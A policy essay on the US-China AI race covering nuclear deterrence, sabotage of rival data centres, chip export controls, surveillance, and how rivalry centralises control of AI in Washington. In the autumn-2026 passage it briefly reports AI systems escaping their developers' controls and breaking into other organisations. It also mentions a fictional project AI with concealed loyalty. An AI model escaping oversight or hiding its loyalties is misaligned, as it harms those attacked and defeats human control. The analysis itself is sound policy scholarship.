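A state that is behind its rival in every respect can still deter an invasion if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. James Fearon applies this argument to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). His main example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Nuclear weapons let it deter an invasion on its own, when it would otherwise have needed a powerful ally to be safe from a determined major power. The United States has thousands more warheads, but this makes no difference.

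Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons existed to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Between nuclear powers, he argues, an intense conflict is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker state can win if it cares more about what is at stake. It therefore needs enough weapons to destroy some of the attacker's cities after a surprise attack, but its arsenal need not match the attacker's.

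An attacker must destroy almost all the weapons at once to remove that threat. The table shows the chance that at least one weapon survives if the attacker has the same probability of destroying each one, independently of the others.

| Weapons | If the attack destroys each with 90% probability | With 99% probability | With 99.9% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
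| 600 | over 99.9% | over 99% | 45% |

An attacker who is 99% sure of destroying any given weapon would still almost certainly face retaliation from a force of 300. Small arsenals are more vulnerable, so a large American lead in AI would threaten North Korea well before it threatened China. The calculation assumes that each weapon's fate is independent, but a cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders could disable the whole force at once. Fearon answers that states can isolate these systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now, and that the effect of such an attack would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

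Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that advanced AI would remove this protection. He expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to make decades of progress in military technology within a few years. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In his view, a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and a lead of months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

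His main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost over 3,000. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If AI made military research ten times as fast, and a country could build new weapons as quickly as it designed them, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, about the gap in the Gulf War. Even on these generous assumptions, the present lead of four months would equal only a little over three years, far less than in his example. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. If it had, the coalition might not have attacked for fear of losing a city.

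Aschenbrenner also points out that Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of the roughly 300 missiles in a large Iranian attack. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the 1% that got through would have caused about three nuclear explosions, so missile defence that works very well against conventional weapons can still be inadequate against nuclear ones.

Fearon replies that the weaker state could respond in the meantime by adding decoys, moving its weapons at random, or keeping submarines in large lakes where enemy ships cannot follow them. If missile defence improved, it could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance. The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation, so even a very good AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders or generals at will, but he doubts nuclear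 weapons would be the worst problem in that case.

Whether Aschenbrenner or Fearon is right depends mostly on whether a leading state could design, build and deploy new weapons before its rival noticed and adapted. If it could, Fearon's countermeasures would come too late. For example, *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 that research would have advanced as much as it normally would in a century, while navies would still be taking delivery of submarines designed for the old conditions. Sensors good enough to find every submarine would still have to be built in large numbers and spread across the oceans, which a rival would probably see. Fearon has the stronger case at present, but it would be much weaker against a state that had kept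 superintelligence to itself for several years.

A lead in AI can still give a state military advantages in conflicts that stay below the nuclear level. Fearon expects early users of AI to gain in wars against states without nuclear weapons and in disputes over land that a nuclear power values but would not risk its cities to keep. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he thinks AI will generally favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can find them.

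### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state that has fallen behind in AI would sabotage the leader's project rather than wait to see whether its own nuclear weapons still protected it. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the United States and China. In their view, neither country can bid for dominance, because each must expect the other to disable its project first.

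Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating measures. A state would start with espionage, then secretly degrade the training of a rival's model, then openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyber weapons. Missile strikes would come next, and broader hostilities last. A state does not need an AI lead to do any of this. Above-ground data centres have no defence against the newest missiles, and they estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. As with a nuclear deterrent, the weaker state needs only enough capability to do the damage, even if its rival has more.

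Sabotage is harder to use as a threat than nuclear retaliation, however, because it has no obvious trigger. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a state would have to guess when a rival's training run had become dangerous. If p is the chance it sees of the rival gaining control over it, L the loss this would cause and c the cost of attacking, it will attack when

p × L > c.

Suppose L is 1,000 and c is 100. A state that sees a 5% chance of being dominated expects to lose 50 and will wait. If a rumour raises its estimate to 20%, the expected loss rises to 200 and it will attack, even though the rival's project has not changed. Karl Mueller similarly argues in his chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. He adds that a victim may be unable to prove who carried out a covert attack, which makes such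 attacks hard to deter by threatening punishment.

Pruet and colleagues argue that if more computing power improves AI gradually, the state that is behind loses little by waiting and has no strong reason to attack. If improvements come abruptly and a small lead quickly becomes decisive, that state has much more reason to attack early. Fearon's argument also applies here, because L is much smaller if leaders trust their nuclear weapons to protect them. With L at 200, the state in the example would attack only if it thought domination more likely than not.

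Sabotage may also not delay a rival for long. Damage to a data centre can set its owner back by months, but the owner keeps its researchers and their methods and can start again elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff should not last for decades, and suggest ways to keep it from leading to war, such as building data centres far from cities and letting AI systems inspect a rival's projects without revealing its secrets. These measures would give each side better evidence for estimating p.

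### Competition between companies

A company can do well without being in the lead. The top place on Epoch's general index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, so each leading developer spent much of that time behind. Anthropic still reached annualised revenue of more than $65 billion, which Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) attribute to coding and to agents that carry out tasks in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the same tasks. Once several models are good enough for a customer's work, price and reliability matter more than rank. Two companies can also gain at the same time, whereas armies on a shared border gain at each other's expense. Customers who are themselves in a contest are an exception. A bank that has to find its own security flaws before criminals do will pay for the best model, even if it already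 has a good one.

### The case for export controls

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Anthropic wants tighter restrictions, and its May 2026 essay describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the gaps in its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the gaps remain, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China uses AI widely in its economy, army and police.

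Anthropic's argument starts from the claim that computing power is the most important input to AI. Developers need it to train models, to run them for customers and to test ideas for better ones. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the American share of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips at about 75% in May 2025 and the Chinese share at about 15%, a ratio of five to one. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Another estimate puts the American advantage at roughly 11 to one if the United States tightens its controls.

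Chinese companies have stayed within months of American ones despite this, in Anthropic's view, because they get around the controls. Smugglers bring in banned chips, and American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese companies also rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. Anthropic also accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts for *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers.

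Anthropic expects a longer lead to give defenders more time to repair software, give the United States more influence over international rules, and reduce the pressure on American companies to release models before testing them properly. The company notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025.

Critics reply that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry and to make better use of the chips it has. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips before the controls began, and that Chinese executives themselves call the chip shortage a main constraint. Both answers are reasonable, but Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, whose cheap models might take its customers, and would benefit from policies that hold them back.

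Another objection comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect major powers to refuse to accept a large disadvantage in AI. Anthropic describes an overwhelming American lead as a deterrent to aggression, while Hendrycks and colleagues see a push for dominance as a reason for the other side to attack data centres. Both think a lead has value, but they disagree about how a rival would respond to the prospect of one. A lead of 12 to 24 months is more likely to alarm Beijing than a lead of four months.

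A longer lead would also not help a country that failed to use it. Anthropic itself warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb the technology. Segal points out that China's Communist Party directs companies towards its own goals. The Pentagon, by contrast, spent much of 2026 removing one of the best American models from its systems.

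### Whether a Chinese lag protects Chinese citizens

Supporters of export controls often cite repression in China as a reason for them. Anthropic argues that the Chinese government is the one most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule, and gives the example of Xinjiang, where facial recognition and the monitoring of communications have allowed repression on a scale that people alone could not achieve. But the example also counts against the argument, because the police in Xinjiang relied on technology that is now mature, and China will keep that technology however far behind the frontier it is.

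A lag in AI delays China's access to new methods of control. If American AI first makes a method possible in January 2028, China will have it in May 2028 if it is four months behind, and in January 2030 if it is two years behind. The lag does not affect methods already in use, such as face matching, number-plate reading and keyword searches. In the several years that the controls on chips have been in force, Chinese courts, censors and police have kept their older systems and added language models to them.

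Export controls could, however, limit how widely the police use a method, because running AI also takes chips. Hong Kong's police do not yet have the computing power to run facial recognition on every camera all the time. But surveillance takes little computing power by the standards of a national government. If the Chinese state used a language model to read 50,000 tokens a month of messages and records for each of 1.1 billion adults, it would process about 1.8 trillion tokens a day. If one chip can process 2,000 tokens a second with a fairly small model, that would take about 10,600 chips. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million chips dedicated to AI, and Segal's ratio would put China's stock at the equivalent of about a million, so the state would need about 1% of it. Police would probably get those chips before any company did, so a shortage would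 mainly affect businesses and researchers.

Chip controls may most help people whom the software cannot yet monitor well. Ryan and colleagues found that most commercial Chinese models are not good enough in Uyghur and Tibetan for the state's monitoring. Training better models takes chips, so a shortage might delay them, but the delay might be short because the state is paying for these models itself.

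The best reply to the threshold argument is that some future methods of control may need frontier AI. Rulers have always needed people to carry out repression, and Anthropic fears that powerful AI will end this dependence. Situational Awareness describes a dictator with millions of robot police, AI that assesses every citizen for dissent, and almost perfect lie detection. None of these exists yet, although Ukrainian ground robots have begun to take prisoners. *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, reports that one of them detected and tracked targets by itself and captured three Russian soldiers in January 2026. If such methods do become possible, a two-year delay would spare Chinese citizens two years of them, and officers or protesters who could still act might use that time to change how the country is governed.

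How well export controls protect Chinese citizens depends on which methods of repression need frontier AI. Robots that can control a crowd without human help plausibly do. Software that reads everyone's messages does not, because the Chinese state can tolerate the extra mistakes a cheaper model makes. Export controls also don't change the government's motives or laws, and they make it harder for Chinese hospitals and universities to get the same chips. Protecting Chinese citizens is therefore a much weaker reason for the controls than protecting American networks, where a few months' delay matters every time someone finds a new security flaw.

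### Two contests

Being behind may matter much less for states other than the United States and China. Späth argues that there are two contests. The United States and China compete for first place, and whichever comes second suffers a loss that grows over time. Every other state competes over the terms on which it depends on foreign chips, data centres and models, and over how well it uses them.

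Open-weight models keep catching up with the leading companies' models, a pattern Späth compares to a rubber band. A company pulls ahead with a new model, and a few months later open-weight models close the gap, partly through distillation. A government without its own frontier developer can then adapt a free model for logistics, public services or the choice of military targets. Lengthening the lag, as Anthropic wants to do, would therefore also delay these states' access to better models. Späth presents the pattern as an observation about recent years and warns that states relying on it could be left behind if companies found a way to prevent copying.

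The American campaign against Iran shows why a state may not need to match the leaders in AI. According to Späth, a US targeting system that used Anthropic's Claude helped planners choose more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In an earlier test, 20 people with the system had matched the work of a 2,000-person team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States had to be better than Iran at this, and its position relative to China made no difference. Another country with a good open-weight model, satellite images and enough aircraft could do much the same to a weak neighbour.

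Späth divides the contests by country, but the type of task matters too. The United States and China compete to be better at finding flaws in each other's software, but each needs only enough nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. Relative capability also matters between smaller states. Fearon, too, gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan was far from the frontier of military technology but ahead of the Armenian forces it fought.

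## How rivalry abroad concentrates control of AI at home

Rivalry between the United States and China gives the US government a reason to gather chips, data and expertise into fewer hands, and gives China's leaders a reason to keep theirs concentrated. Whoever controls AI to beat a foreign rival could also use it at home. Scholars have argued for decades over whether preparing for war strengthens rulers against their own people.

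### What war did to states

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that European kings built central states without meaning to. They wanted to defeat their rivals, which took money, men and supplies. They set up tax offices, courts and police forces to collect these, and disarmed the local lords who might resist. War loans helped raise the French national debt from 300 million francs in 1595 to about 3 billion in 1715, roughly 18 years of royal revenue. British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. Taxes and spending rarely fell back to their old level after a war, so states kept much of what they had built to fight it.

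Tilly also compared governments to gangsters. He argued that a government runs a protection racket when it exaggerates or provokes a foreign danger and then charges its citizens for safety from it. He admitted that his essay, which was meant to set out a theory, contained "no evidence worthy of the name".

In *Outside-In* (2010), the political scientist Douglas Gibler explained how a threat to a state might give its leader lasting power. The threat gives opposition politicians a strong reason to support the leader, even outside democracies, and the leader then uses this support to weaken the institutions that could block future policies. *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, by Karreth, Tir and Gibler, uses a similar argument to explain why some democracies collapse. A lingering threat leads a state to keep a large land army and a strong executive, which together weaken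 democratic institutions.

Gibler's theory is about threats to a state's own territory. China claims no American territory, so the theory gives little reason to expect Americans to rally behind a president over AI. It applies better to Taiwan, and perhaps to China, whose government regards Taiwan as its own territory.

Other scholars argue that wars forced rulers to share power. Tilly himself noted that when ordinary people resisted taxes and conscription hard enough, rulers conceded legal rights, assemblies and courts of appeal. The political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth develop this idea in *Forged Through Fire*. According to NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*, they contrast medieval armoured cavalry, which needed few peasants and left aristocrats in charge, with the large infantries of the gunpowder age, for which elites had to make concessions. They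 also point out that the US military began actively recruiting black soldiers only when it ran desperately short of men in the Second World War. Black Americans became increasingly valued as voters afterwards.

The size of armies depended heavily on technology. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, a large army had to live off the land it marched through, and it starved if it grew too big or stayed too long. After 1859, when France first made heavy use of trains in a war, armies grew into the millions, and some states mobilised 10% or more of their people. After about 1970, when cruise missiles let states strike accurately from a distance, armies shrank. Countries with more railway track also mobilised a larger share of their population. The researchers are confident that this is not because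 warlike states built more track, since with a few exceptions governments did not do so. They don't have the same confidence about missiles, which may have appealed most to states that already wanted smaller armies.

These figures cast doubt on the idea that mass armies brought democracy. In *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that once rulers relied on conscripts, they provided public services and took less for themselves so that people would be willing to fight. They date the growth of armies to the late eighteenth century, but Onorato and colleagues found little sign that armies grew after the French Revolution of 1789. If armies grew mainly after 1859, rights that people had won earlier need another explanation. Mass armies also fought for Hitler and Stalin, who could force people to serve without giving them a say. The United States has kept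 holding competitive elections since it ended its draft in 1973. The need for soldiers is probably one of several reasons why rulers concede rights, along with the need for taxes and labour.

### What automation would take away

When rulers needed millions of soldiers, fear of a foreign enemy strengthened the public's position, because a ruler who treated his people too badly might lose the next war. With an automated army, the same fear would make the ruler depend on whoever supplies the chips, models and robots. If a country of 100 million people mobilises 10% of them, it has 10 million soldiers, and almost every family has something to bargain with. If 50,000 engineers and operators could run its forces, only one person in 2,000 would have that bargaining power.

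Rivalry can also shift power inside both states even when neither gains an advantage over the other. Tilly borrows an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane, in which a prince spends 50 on holding off foreign enemies and keeping his subjects in order, collects 75 in taxes and keeps the remaining 25. Suppose 30 of the 50 goes on foreign enemies and 20 on order at home. AI then makes both kinds of force more effective. The prince still has to spend 30 on foreign enemies, because they have AI too. But if his subjects have little to match his AI, keeping order might cost him only 5. He would then spend 35 and keep 40, although he would be no safer from his enemies.

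Tilly saw something similar in twentieth-century states that received their weapons from a superpower. European rulers had built their armies through long struggles with their own subjects, and the resulting agreements made them vulnerable to courts, assemblies and "withdrawals of credit, services, and expertise". Rulers armed from abroad had made no such agreements, and their armies overshadowed every other institution. A government that bought an automated army from a few companies would be in a similar position towards its own public. It would still depend on expertise, but engineers and executives would be the ones able to withdraw it.

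Ferejohn worries that democracy may atrophy if the state no longer needs ordinary citizens for any major undertaking. That danger is some way off, because robots still cannot hold a town or arrest anyone who resists. Citizens of democracies also keep their votes, which the law protects whether or not the army needs those citizens.

### Washington's measures, 2024 to 2026

In the United States, the rivalry with China has already shaped who makes decisions about AI. The table lists the main steps.

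| Measure | Foreign rivalry in the official case for it | What moved to the centre | What stayed voluntary or unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, November 2024 | China, by name | Nothing, since it was advice to Congress | Everything |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | A race for "global technology dominance" | Scientific data and computing, under the Energy Department | Companies kept their own models |
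| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | A race with adversaries | Lawsuits against states, under the Justice Department | State laws stand unless a court or Congress overturns them |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | President Trump's warnings that a slowdown could help Chinese firms | Nothing | The companies' promises |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October 2026 | The risk of not being first | Coordination of AI policy, under the intelligence chief | The Force got no new powers over companies |
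| Justice Department task force, 13 October 2026 | Misuse by foreign states, among others | Oversight of criminal and civil cases about AI | Companies' duties under the law |

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The top recommendation of the 32 in its annual report was to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to" AGI, according to MeriTalk. The commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. It described the United States and China as "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. A freelance journalist called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare" in the Obsolete Newsletter. Two of the commissioners explained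 the proposal in Axios (2025), when both parties wanted to outcompete China and neither the administration nor Congress planned much regulation.

A year later, the White House called the Genesis Mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*. The comparison overstates the mission, because the Manhattan Project built a weapon that only the government would own, while the Genesis Mission builds a research platform on which the Energy Department is to train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses. The department will assemble open data, results of federally funded research and some proprietary data, according to *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (Nuclear News, 2025). This gives one department an unusually rich collection of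 data, but it doesn't give the government a frontier model.

The US government also spends far less on AI than the companies do. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. In the 1940s the government could hire the leading physicists for the Manhattan Project and pay for all of it. To run a comparable AI project now, it would have to take over, merge or outspend the leading companies.

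The measures of autumn 2026 came after a run of incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' controls and broke into other organisations. Technology executives signed a commitment to police themselves, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The same day, he ordered federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence". Five days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

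Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration does not present the Super Intelligence Force as a regulator. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Under its charter, it is to propose ways to strengthen the federal response to hacks and other incidents under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Force is important because of its members, who include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate AI companies, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. It answers to the president and his chief of staff.

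The Justice Department followed with its own task force, which absorbed the unit that was suing states. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle. This can stop two offices from working on the same case, but it could also let a few appointees shield a company the president likes or pursue one he dislikes. The task force is so new that there is no evidence of either. Its founding memo also assigns it to advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

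These steps moved authority from the states to Washington, and within Washington towards the White House, but took no chips or models from companies. The White House has so far used this authority mainly to prevent rules. In Tilly's history, rivalry drove rulers to tax and conscript, but in the United States it has mostly given the president an argument for leaving companies alone and stopping the states from regulating them.

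### Resistance from states, courts and voters

States have continued to legislate on AI. Since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. A New York law with similar duties takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring and promotion. A president cannot repeal these laws by executive order, so the administration has to persuade judges, case by case, that the laws conflict with federal law or the Constitution. The courts have also restrained the executive directly, most clearly when Judge Lin ruled that most of the government's measures against Anthropic were unlawful.

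The opposition has not rallied behind the president either, as it might if China threatened American territory. Members of both parties want more controls on AI, and Khaleej Times reports that voters are pressing them to slow it down. Democrats won new majorities in Congress in November 2026, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate AI companies' dealings with the administration. Both parties want to beat China, but that has not made them trust the president with AI.

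In late September the two rivals announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. But on 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing the technology, and five days later he announced the Force. Centralisation at home therefore went ahead while relations were improving slightly, though the timing proves little because one agreement to talk hardly ends a rivalry.

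### Cause or excuse

In China, by comparison, the Communist Party directed the country's technology long before the contest over AI, so the present rivalry cannot have caused that control. The Golden Shield surveillance project dates from 1998, and the government published a national plan for AI leadership in 2017, five years before the United States restricted sales of advanced chips. Segal describes a decade of policy to move useful technology quickly from companies to the armed forces.

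An earlier rivalry might have, however. The Party took power after a civil war and a Japanese invasion, and fought American troops in Korea little more than a year later. Under Tilly's theory, those wars would explain the Party's tight organisation. Such a state can later use its powers for other purposes, just as European states kept taxes high in peacetime.

Beijing gives companies goals and Washington shields them from rules, and each has cited the AI race as a reason to do what it already preferred. If the race alone determined how governments behave, the two countries should be growing more alike. Weeks (2014), in *External Threats and Domestic Public Opinion*, argues that leaders outside democracies have more freedom to inflate a threat, which would make it easier for Beijing to use the race as an excuse. American leaders face newspapers, courts and rival politicians who can dispute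 their account of how close China is.

One way to tell whether rivalry is a measure's cause or its excuse is to ask whether the measure would help against the rival. Guarding companies' models from foreign thieves plainly would. Fighting state rules on discrimination in hiring would help very little, because those rules do not affect how fast anyone can train models. The administration's better argument is that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for small companies, but a single federal standard would solve that problem as well as having no standard would. On this evidence, the rivalry with China is a real concern that officials also use to justify measures that have little to do with it.

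### One national project or several

The commission's proposal for a single programme remains the clearest case in which a gain abroad would bring a loss at home. A national project might lengthen the lead over China, but it would remove the companies best able to notice if its leaders misused it.

The case for pooling a country's AI computing capacity begins with chips. Segal estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing clusters and China 15%. The table uses this estimate to compare the largest project in each country if capacity were split equally among five developers or gathered in one project.

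| | China splits its chips among five developers | China pools its chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States splits its chips among five developers | 15% against 3% (5 to 1) | 15% against 15% (even) |
| The United States pools its chips | 75% against 3% (25 to 1) | 75% against 15% (5 to 1) |

Pooling improves the American ratio fivefold whatever China does, and it does the same for China whatever the United States does, so the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If both pool, the ratio returns to 5 to 1, where it began, but each country is left with a single project and nobody at home to check it.

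The table overstates what pooling would achieve. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and a project that took all the chips would shut down much of the industry. Chinese developers have also stayed within months of American ones despite having fewer chips, so a ratio of 25 to 1 might lengthen the American lead much less than the ratio suggests.

Safety is a stronger argument for a single project. In a chapter of the Kreps and colleagues volume, Miles Brundage warns that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that companies already do so. The top place on Epoch AI's index changed hands about every seven weeks between early 2024 and mid-2026, so a company that stopped for two months to test a model would probably lose its place to another American company. A single project with a four-month lead over China could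 spend two months on tests and still be ahead, but officials who believe that the risk of not being first is high may prefer to keep the full lead.

Supporters can also argue that elected officials should control such a powerful technology, but in practice the president and a few appointees would control it, working in secret. Supporters can add that one site is easier to guard than five, but a single site also gives spies and saboteurs one target. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to attack this kind of project, a visible national race for superintelligence.

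The strongest argument against a single project is that there would be no rival to compare it with. Davidson and colleagues' fictional Dr Reeves succeeds because nobody outside his project has AI good enough to find the loyalty he has hidden. When companies compete, staff can resign and work elsewhere, officials can get a second opinion on what a model can do, and it is hard for any one company to conceal a breakthrough for long. A single project might also choose a poor line of research and have no competitor to expose the mistake.

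Pooling would also have limited benefits. If Fearon is right that even a large lead could not disarm a nuclear power, pooling would give an advantage in espionage and smaller conflicts, while the loss of domestic checks would apply to everything the project could do. The case for pooling would be stronger if China were about to gain the kind of lead Aschenbrenner describes. A government might then accept a single project as an emergency measure, but Tilly's ratchet suggests it would be hard to dismantle afterwards.

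Companies can cooperate without merging. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume as Brundage, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware to distinguish military from civilian AI. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of profitable markets. Common rules on testing could also let all of them slow down without any of them falling behind the others. The cartel's members could set standards that keep newcomers out, but several developers would remain able to check one another.

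Clayton's Force could recommend any of these courses in its report, due around the beginning of February 2027. The Force's charter covers only existing powers, and a project on the scale the commission imagined would need money from Congress, whose majorities will have changed by then.
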